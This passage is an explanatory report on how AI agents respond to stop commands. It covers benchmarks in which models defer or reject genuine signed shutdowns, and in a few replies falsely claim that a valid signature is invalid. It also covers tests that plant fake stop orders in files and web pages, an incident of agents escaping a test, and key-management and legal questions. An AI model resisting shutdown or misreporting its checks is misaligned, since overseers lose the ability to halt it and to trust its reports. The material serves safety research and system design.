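Some models continued even after the controller had confirmed the signature. These cases make up 60.8 per cent of the non-compliant replies on SWE-chat, 25.1 per cent on SWE-bench and 11.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench. However, the published rates imply that only about 1.1 per cent of all replies with a "verified" result on SWE-chat were non-compliant, and a smaller share on the other two datasets.

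Some of this non-compliance may come from confusion about the commands. In 18.5 per cent of the non-compliant SWE-chat replies that the team could classify by reason, the model accepted the stop in words, asked for no delay and mentioned no unfinished work, but chose DEFER. A person would take such a reply as agreement, but the harness would treat it as a request to wait.

In other replies, the model put its work ahead of stopping. Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then deferred it because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". The same model treated the budget warning, which explicitly ordered it to stop, as a deadline, and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

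On Terminal-Bench, the most common stated reason for not complying was that the stop command looked suspicious, which accounted for 38.6 per cent of non-compliant replies. Most of the replies giving this reason came from Qwen 3.8 27B, and few used the signature check that could have shown whether the command was genuine. Qwen failed to comply with 21.6 per cent of the stops near the start of a recording but only 2.9 per cent of those near the end, largely because it labelled fewer of the later ones suspicious.

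In a few replies, the model claimed that the signature was invalid, although every signature in the study was genuine. An operator therefore should not rely on the model's own account of whether a check succeeded. The stated reasons are also weak evidence of what caused the behaviour, because another AI model sorted them into categories and in more than half of the SWE-bench cases the model gave no reason.

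### How much the signature helped

Biyani and colleagues also ran the six stops on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench as plain text, with no trusted operator, signature or VALIDATE command. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's non-compliance was 47.5 per cent without the protocol and 11.7 per cent with it. Anthropic's Fable 5 went from 23.0 per cent without it to 0 per cent with it. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the exception, with higher non-compliance under the protocol (8.5 per cent) than without it (6.7 per cent).

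These pairs of figures are not quite comparable, because the scoring differs. Without the protocol, a reply that contained neither a decision nor an attempt to continue counted as non-compliant. With the protocol, it went into a separate category. A fairer comparison is how often a model failed to register a stop for any reason:

| Model (Terminal-Bench 2) | Non-compliant with protocol | No stop registered with protocol | No stop registered without protocol |
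|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 26.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 28.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 5.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 6.1% | 23.0% |

Six of the seven models still did better with the protocol, but Qwen's and Fable 5's improvements were smaller than in the headline figures. On SWE-bench, Fable 5 registered a stop in 97.1 per cent of tests with the protocol and 96.3 per cent without it.

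DeepSeek registered a stop in 93.3 per cent of the plain-text tests on Terminal-Bench but only 71.5 per cent of those with the protocol. The required format may explain the drop. With the protocol, a reply counted as a stop only if it contained the exact command, an empty list of further commands and the right value in another field. Writing "I am stopping" did not count. Some of DeepSeek's missed stops may have been attempts to stop that failed to meet these rules. If so, the protocol itself caused those misses, much as an expired key makes a robot reject a genuine order.

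It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the signature. The protocol gave the model advance notice that stop commands might arrive, the operator's identity and exact instructions for responding, and each stop included a reminder that the model could verify it. Any of these could make a model more likely to halt. GPT-5.6-Sol received a "verified" result in only 6.9 per cent of its Terminal-Bench tests but registered a stop in 99.7 per cent. It evidently did not need that result to do so, though the offer of verification may have made the stop more credible.

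On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply in 1.8 per cent of tests after a "verified" result and in 28.7 per cent of the others. This looks like better evidence for checking, but Qwen chose when to check, and a model already inclined to stop may also be more inclined to verify. A trial that gave every model the same instructions and varied only whether the signature check was available would test whether the check itself improves compliance.

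### Stops hidden in files

The team also tested whether models would obey a false stop by placing the overseer's order inside material the agent read during its work, such as spreadsheets, code files and database results. Each model received 32 of these planted stops, and the correct response was to ignore them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26, Grok 4.6 obeyed 15, GPT-5.6-Sol obeyed 12, Kimi and DeepSeek obeyed 5 each, Fable 5 obeyed one, and Qwen obeyed none. Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents with no way to check a request's source face a tradeoff between ignoring genuine stops and obeying planted ones, since the models best at obeying genuine stops are the easiest to halt with planted ones.

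The trade-off is probably weaker than that. The genuine stop orders came in six versions, but the planted ones all used a single version, the overseer's order, which most models obeyed readily. When only that version is counted, and without signatures, Fable 5 stopped for 96 per cent of the genuine Terminal-Bench orders and 3 per cent of the planted ones. Kimi and DeepSeek stopped for every genuine order and about 16 per cent of the planted ones. These three models could tell genuine orders from planted ones fairly well by where they appeared, but Gemini clearly did not. Each model was tested on only 32 planted stops, 20 of them in code files, so small differences between models mean little.

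The team planted stops only in the runs without the protocol, so they did not test whether a model with a signature check would use it to reject a planted stop. The appendices do not report any test of a forged signature either, although the discussion mentions "baseline forged requests". Every check that the controller accepted on the two benchmarks came back "verified". The study therefore shows how models treat genuine signed stops, but it provides no evidence that signatures protect models against false ones, and that protection is the main reason for using authentication on a robot.

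No test halted a running agent either. The models received recordings, the team blocked any further task commands, and a reply of TERMINATE ended only the test. The models may also have recognised that the situation was artificial. Two other AI models rated how much the transcripts looked like evaluations, and their average scores were about 0.95 out of 1 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench. SWE-chat scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 they gave to real use, so its results are probably the best guide to ordinary work.

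### What developers publish about stopping

A model's response to a stop also depends on how its developer has trained it, and the large developers publish parts of their approach.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions from OpenAI, developers and users each have a level of authority, and that the model should follow the higher authority when they conflict. Under the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, the model should obey users and developers except in specific categories, such as requests for help with serious harm (OpenAI, 2025). By that general rule, it should obey a user who types "stop". OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August 2026, and the changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not mention shutdown.

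A ranking like this resolves conflicts only if the model knows where each instruction came from. Even if Ash had followed the ranking perfectly, the stranger's order would have had the owner's authority, because Ash had the wrong person recorded as its owner.

Anthropic relies on *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a long description of the character and values it wants its model to have. The document plays a central part in training, and all other guidance is supposed to agree with it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. ShutdownMod provides some evidence of how far models from one company can differ. When Biyani and colleagues put a plain, unsigned stop command into 50 bug-fixing tasks, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 failed to comply in 44 per cent of them, while Opus 5 and Fable 5 complied in all of them.

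Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) tracks the risk of "loss of control", in which a model undermines human control so effectively that nobody can reliably direct, modify or shut it down. This definition covers a model that resists genuine stop commands but would not cover an agent that shuts down for any stranger, although that agent's owner has lost control of it in another sense.

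The three approaches address different parts of the problem. OpenAI's ranking is the most directly useful for a stop command of doubtful origin, since it at least makes the source matter. But such rules cannot prove who sent the message, however well a developer writes them and trains the model to follow them.

### Stopping someone else's agent

Some people want agents to obey unsigned stop commands because they need to halt agents that belong to somebody else. The operator of a website under attack by a hostile agent has no key that the agent would recognise, but can put text on the site's pages for the agent to read.

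Lee, Kim and Park built the KILLBENCH benchmark to measure how well this works (*Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, 2026). It contains 550 harmful requests in eight areas, such as harassment, collecting personal data and scanning websites for weaknesses. Operators have told some of the agents to ignore any stop command they find on a page, and one agent is built on a model without its usual safety training. The researchers tried four kinds of stopping text, from a legal notice citing real statutes to wording that a program had optimised.

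A text stop can fail because the agent never reads it, or because the agent reads it and carries on. KILLBENCH measures only the second kind. It places the text on the second page of every run, so its results are upper limits on what a website operator could expect.

Some agents refuse the harmful request before they reach the text, and the text deserves no credit for those. The main score therefore leaves them out:

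conditional stop rate = share that halt on reading the text / (1 − share that refuse beforehand).

Suppose that 40 of 100 runs end in a refusal before the second page, and another 30 halt as soon as the agent reads the text. The conditional stop rate is then 0.30 / (1 − 0.40), or 50 per cent.

Lee and colleagues also gave agents 250 harmless tasks on pages with the same text, because a text that halted every agent would score perfectly on the harmful tasks. They divide the drop in the completion rate for harmless tasks by the share of harmful runs that the text halts, so a text that halted only hostile agents would have a ratio of 0. If legitimate agents completed 60 per cent of their tasks without the text and 45 per cent with it, and the text halted 30 per cent of harmful runs, the ratio would be 0.15 / 0.30, or 0.5.

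None of the four texts achieved that. Whether an agent halted was probabilistic and depended heavily on the underlying model. All four texts also disrupted harmless agents. Lee and colleagues present the benchmark as a way to measure the problem, not as a solution.

If developers trained agents to obey only signed stops, this defence would largely disappear. The loss would be modest, because the defence is already unreliable, especially against operators who prepare their agents to ignore it, and because defenders have other methods. According to *The Law of Stop*, in July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion by hundreds of agents without knowing whose they were. They turned out to be OpenAI's and had escaped from a test. Hugging Face used its own security measures, which did not require the agents' cooperation.

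### Whether to obey an unsigned stop

The best argument for obeying every stop command is that the person who notices a problem may not have a signing key. Yue owned the agent and was watching it delete her email, but she had only a phone and a chat window. If the agent had required a signature, it would also have had a reason to ignore her.

There is also some evidence that too little stopping is a more common problem than too much. *The Law of Stop* examines 1,213 recorded incidents of harm from AI and finds no stop in about 80 per cent of them. The figure is only suggestive, because two language models classified the incidents and a collection of harmful incidents will contain few cases in which someone stopped the system in time. Even when everyone is able to stop a system, it is possible that no one will. The article also describes a man caught in an escalator at a station near Boston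 in February 2026. People walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died.

One argument against obeying every stop command is that an agent that reads web pages and email is exposed to far more strangers than an escalator is. Anyone who can get the agent to read a sentence could halt it, from anywhere and as often as they liked. Gemini's 26 planted stops show that this takes little skill. The harm would be greatest for agents whose work must not be interrupted, such as one that watches a network for intruders.

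Training a model to obey only signed stops may also make it too quick to suspect forgery, so that it rejects genuine orders. Qwen obeyed none of the planted stops, but it produced most of the Terminal-Bench replies that dismissed a genuine, signed stop as suspicious.

The earlier rule for robots is useful here: obey a doubtful stop if the chance that it is genuine, p, exceeds F / (F + M), where F is the harm from a false stop and M the harm from a missed one. If a missed stop is 20 times as harmful as a false one, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5 per cent. An unsigned "stop" from the owner's own chat account is far above that. An order in the middle of a spreadsheet is probably far below it, since operators have little reason to put their stop commands there. The route by which a stop arrives can therefore justify different responses even without a signature:

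| How the stop arrives | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| With a valid signature | The harness halts the agent without consulting the model |
| Unsigned, from the owner's account | The agent pauses at once and resumes only when the owner confirms |
| In a file, web page or tool result | The agent keeps working and reports the text to its owner |

Pausing makes F smaller, because the agent keeps its place in the task and a false stop loses only the time until the owner responds. The harness should identify the owner's account by its permanent ID, so that someone who copies the owner's display name isn't mistaken for the owner. Someone who takes over the account could still pause the agent, but they could also give it much more harmful orders.

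A signed stop should not need the model's agreement. Once the harness can verify the signature, asking the model to decide as well only adds another way for the stop to fail. ShutdownMod left the decision to the model in order to measure the model's behaviour.

Text in a file can be a good reason to stop, even though it has no authority as an order. If an agent is about to update a database and finds a notice that the database is under maintenance, it should take the notice into account, much as it would an error message. The agent can check whether the notice is true, which it could not do with an anonymous command to halt.

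## Who may sign a stop

A valid signature on a stop command shows that someone used a particular key, but not that they had the right to use it. If a technician leaves a company on Friday and nobody revokes their key, a stop command they sign on Monday still passes the check.

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez separates the technical means of stopping a system from the authority to stop it. Different people often hold the two. A cloud provider can cut power to a server without having the right to end a customer's work, and a hospital director may have the right to halt a surgical robot but no key that the robot accepts. *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly argues that current protocols can establish that an AI agent had technical authorisation for an action, but not whether anyone validly granted the legal authority behind it.

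### Who holds the keys

A signing key shared by a whole team hides which member sent a stop, and when one person leaves, all the others need a new key. Separate keys avoid both problems. The command handler then keeps a list of public keys with the powers of each, and consults it after checking the signature. A company that runs AI agents for customers might use a list like this:

| Key holder | May stop | May resume |
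|---|---|---|
| Customer | Own sessions | Own sessions, unless the company stopped them |
| Engineer on duty | Any session | None |
| Head of security | Any session, or the whole service | Any session, with a second signature |

The engineer has wide powers to stop and none to resume, because resume commands need the stricter rule.

Anyone who can edit the list of authorized signers can give themselves authority without stealing a key, so the list needs as much protection as the stop handler. *The Law of Stop* argues that authentication, the check on the sender's authority and the means of carrying out the stop should all operate independently of the agent. Private keys should also be kept separate from the agent. If an engineer keeps a signing key in the account that runs a coding agent, the agent's software may be able to use it, so a valid signature is weak evidence that the engineer sent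 the command.

### Cancelling a stolen key

If someone steals a key, the company has to make every handler that accepts it start rejecting it. The company can publish a list of cancelled keys, but an attacker who blocks the link can keep that list from reaching a robot. It can instead issue certificates that expire after a day, so that a stolen key works for at most a day even if no message gets through. The handler may then reject a genuine stop because the operator's device failed to renew its certificate that morning. If the system uses a shared secret key instead of a signature, someone has to replace the key at both ends by pairing the devices again.

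A handler can treat stop and resume commands differently. On a crane whose brakes hold the load, it can reasonably obey a stop signed with a key that expired yesterday, since most expired keys are still held by their owners, but refuse a resume command signed with the same key. This reasoning doesn't extend to a key that has been reported stolen, because its owner presumably has a new one and anyone still using the old one is probably the thief.

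Cancelling keys can also cause missed stops. If someone cancels every operator's key, nobody can stop the machine remotely, even though the link and every check work correctly. Cancelling a stop key should therefore require at least as much authority as resuming the machine, and a handler with no valid stop key on its list should halt.

### When nobody with a key answers

If only one person has a key for signing stop commands, that person may be asleep or on a plane when a stop is needed. A company can give keys to deputies or lock a spare in a safe, but each extra key is another that could be stolen.

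Where an agent controls physical equipment, *The Law of Stop* proposes a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use without credentials. This suits a robot because the people beside it can see the danger and are the ones at risk. A hosted agent has nobody beside it, so the nearest equivalent is probably to let any employee pause it without a signature and to require a key for a more lasting stop.

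A heartbeat from the key holder would also solve the problem, since the system would halt if the holder disappeared. But the system would also halt whenever the holder's phone ran out of battery.

### Requiring two signatures out of three

A company can also require several people to sign. Suppose three people hold keys. Each has a 2 per cent chance in a given year of losing the key to a thief or misusing it, and a 90 per cent chance of answering an urgent call within a minute. If q is the chance of something happening to one of them, the chance of it happening to at least two is

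3q²(1 − q) + q³.

| Signatures needed | Chance in a year that a wrongful stop is possible | Chance that a genuine stop is not ready within a minute |
|---|---|---|
| One, from one named person | 2% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 0.12% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.0008% | 27.1% |

Requiring signatures from any two of the three key holders, instead of any one, makes wrongful stops about 50 times less likely but late urgent stops 28 times more likely. Both are still less likely than with a single named key holder. These figures assume that problems affect the three people independently, but one fraudulent email could fool all of them, and one phone outage could cut all of them off.

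Requiring two signatures slows a stop even when everyone answers. If the three people respond after 20, 60 and 150 seconds, a system that needs one signature stops after 20 seconds, and a system that needs two stops after 60. In the extra 40 seconds, a vehicle moving at 2 metres a second travels 80 metres, and AI agents working at the pace of those in Deochake's test would make about 155 tool calls.

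It therefore makes sense to require one signature to pause a system and two to shut it down permanently or start it again. For systems that run only while they have permission, requiring more signatures makes them easier to stop. If a chip needs licences signed by all three people, as in the joint signing that Petrie recommends, any one of them can halt it by refusing to sign.

### Recognising an operator by movement

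A key doesn't identify the person using it, so some researchers have tried to recognise the operator directly. *Continuous Operator Authentication for Teleoperated Systems Using Hidden Markov Models* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who takes over a session after the surgeon has logged in, for example with stolen credentials. The system it describes checks whether incoming movement commands look like that surgeon's.

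Ten people aged 18 to 28 wore virtual reality headsets and moved a ring from peg to peg with a haptic controller, a device that pushes back against the user's hand. They practised 10 to 15 times, then did the task five times while the team recorded the ring's velocity and orientation and the force they applied. The method works as follows:

1. The team divides each recording into three gestures: carrying the ring to the next peg, inserting it and pulling it out.
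2. For each person and gesture, they train a hidden Markov model. This describes a movement as a series of unobserved stages, with probabilities for passing from one stage to the next and for the measurements each stage produces.
3. During a new session, the system takes the latest second of movement and calculates how likely each person's models are to have produced it.

Training the system requires only the genuine operator's movements, which is useful because nobody can collect examples of every possible impostor. With one-second samples, the system was right 70 per cent of the time in the virtual reality task and 81 per cent of the time on existing recordings from da Vinci surgical robots. It could also detect a simulated impersonation as it happened.

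The method is poorly suited to a stop button. One second of movement gives the system 600 numbers (60 readings of ten values each), while a button press gives it only a time and perhaps a duration and a pressure. Yan and colleagues call authentication from single actions "highly volatile", and note that systems based on typing or touchscreens usually combine several actions for reliability. Someone pressing stop in an emergency may also move very differently from usual. Even if a press were as informative as a second of surgery, the check would be wrong three times in ten, which is far too often to make a stop command depend on it.

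Continuous recognition could instead stop the robot when the operator's movements no longer match the surgeon's. This use is more natural, but the error rate is still too high. Suppose the system wrongly rejects the genuine surgeon in 30 per cent of one-second samples, independently, and halts the robot after five rejections in a row. By the formula for missed heartbeats, it would interrupt the surgeon about every 10 minutes, or about every 83 minutes if it erred in 19 per cent of samples.

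Touch may be more useful for logging in than for signing a stop. According to Yan and colleagues, earlier researchers found that people handle haptic devices in distinctive ways, and used this to build a behavioural password for the start of a session. An operator can take several seconds to log in, and checking identity then keeps the stop button simple.

### European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI, such as systems used in hiring and education. Providers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". As *The Law of Stop* points out, the Act does not specify who may order the halt or on what evidence, and no public authority can use the button. Another article requires an organisation using a high-risk system to suspend that use if it has reason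 to think the system presents a risk.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that it postpones the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. AI in machinery will fall mainly under machinery law instead. The original Act could have subjected such AI to both sets of rules, and the Omnibus removes the overlap, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

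The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is due to apply from 20 January 2027. Under its section on protection against corruption, connecting another device to a machine, even remotely, must not create a hazardous situation, and manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and intentional corruption. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazardous situation.

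Neither the machinery rules nor the AI Act expressly requires anyone to authenticate a stop command. The machinery rules come closer, but they are about hazards. A manufacturer would struggle to meet them with a crane that a stranger could start by radio. But a forged stop that leaves the load hanging safely from the brakes may create no hazard, so the manufacturer could argue that the stop needs no authentication. That argument would fail for a walking robot that falls downstairs when it halts. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use or performance. A forged stop is arguably such an attempt, but the Act does not mention stops in this context.

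### The US AI Kill Switch Act

Hall's article describes the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. The bill covers AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company offering them to others earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Such a company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

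The bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order any of these measures after a "covered incident", such as an AI system causing at least 10 deaths, concealing its actions from a monitor, or pursuing goals that nobody gave it. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order, which the department would verify. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

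The bill therefore covers in some detail who may give the order and whether the company carries it out, but not how the company should establish that an order is authentic. The order goes to a company's staff, not directly to its computers, so a forger would have to deceive people. The penalty for ignoring a genuine order is so large that staff who are unsure would have a strong reason to obey first and check later. Rules under the bill, due within 90 days of its enactment, could require the department and the companies to agree on a verification method in advance.

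Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Otherwise, someone will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January 2027. In September, the Senate blocked a separate proposal for an AI shutdown mechanism, the AI Emergency Button Act (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026).

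### Forty instruments, seven binding stops

*The Law of Stop* surveys forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and finds binding stop requirements in only seven: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. That count is generous because it includes enacted rules that do not apply yet, as well as California's law, which requires a company to withdraw a customer's licence only if the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content. Only the EU's act, Vietnam's law and one of the Korean laws provide a way to stop a system in operation.

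Under that Korean law, the head of any central government agency can require a provider to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and the provider must comply unless it has good cause not to. Authentication matters even when the authority to stop is this clear, because a provider might have to recognise a genuine order from any of these agencies, perhaps one that has never contacted it. *The Law of Stop* warns that giving more parties the authority to stop a system creates more chances to impersonate one of them. It argues that recipients must authenticate the command and verify that its sender may require that particular intervention.

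### Should governments hold the power?

Giella reports that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates objects that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist shutdown, and that he prefers mandatory monitoring. Lieu replies that powerful systems can already go rogue or resist human intervention, and that the government needs clear authority before one causes a catastrophe. The two proposals are compatible, since people would need monitoring to know when to order a stop.

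Incident records partly support Gates on ordinary AI harms and Lieu on agents. *The Law of Stop* identifies 632 incidents in which a stop was possible but absent. The missing element was legal or institutional authority in 506 of them and technical capacity in 126. But many of these cases involve deepfakes and similar content, which the study classed as legal gaps by default, and shutting down a whole AI system would be a crude remedy for those. Among incidents involving agentic systems, 30 lacked technical capacity and only 5 lacked authority. For agents, the bill's duty to maintain a working stop may therefore matter more than the government's power to order one.

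Another objection is that governments may stop systems without good reason. On 12 June 2026, the US government used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until 1 July. The government cited a way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic argued that the weakness was narrow and already known, but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process.

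Supporters of a statute can cite the same case, because it shows that the government can already force a shutdown without one, and a dedicated law could at least set limits. *The Law of Stop* proposes that every emergency order name the activity to be stopped, give reasons, expire after a short period unless renewed, and state the conditions for resuming.

The US bill meets this standard only in part. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The bill requires the response to be proportionate, but sets no expiry date or conditions for resuming.

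The power may also fail when it is most needed. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that it would still depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies, and that future models might bypass the switch. Fines cannot affect a model that has bypassed its switch, but the bill's penalties are a fairly good answer to the concern about companies. For a company that only just meets the bill's revenue threshold, $20 million is nearly 15 times its average daily revenue from the system.

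The bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it, the July intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems that a company offers to others. The intrusion began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released.
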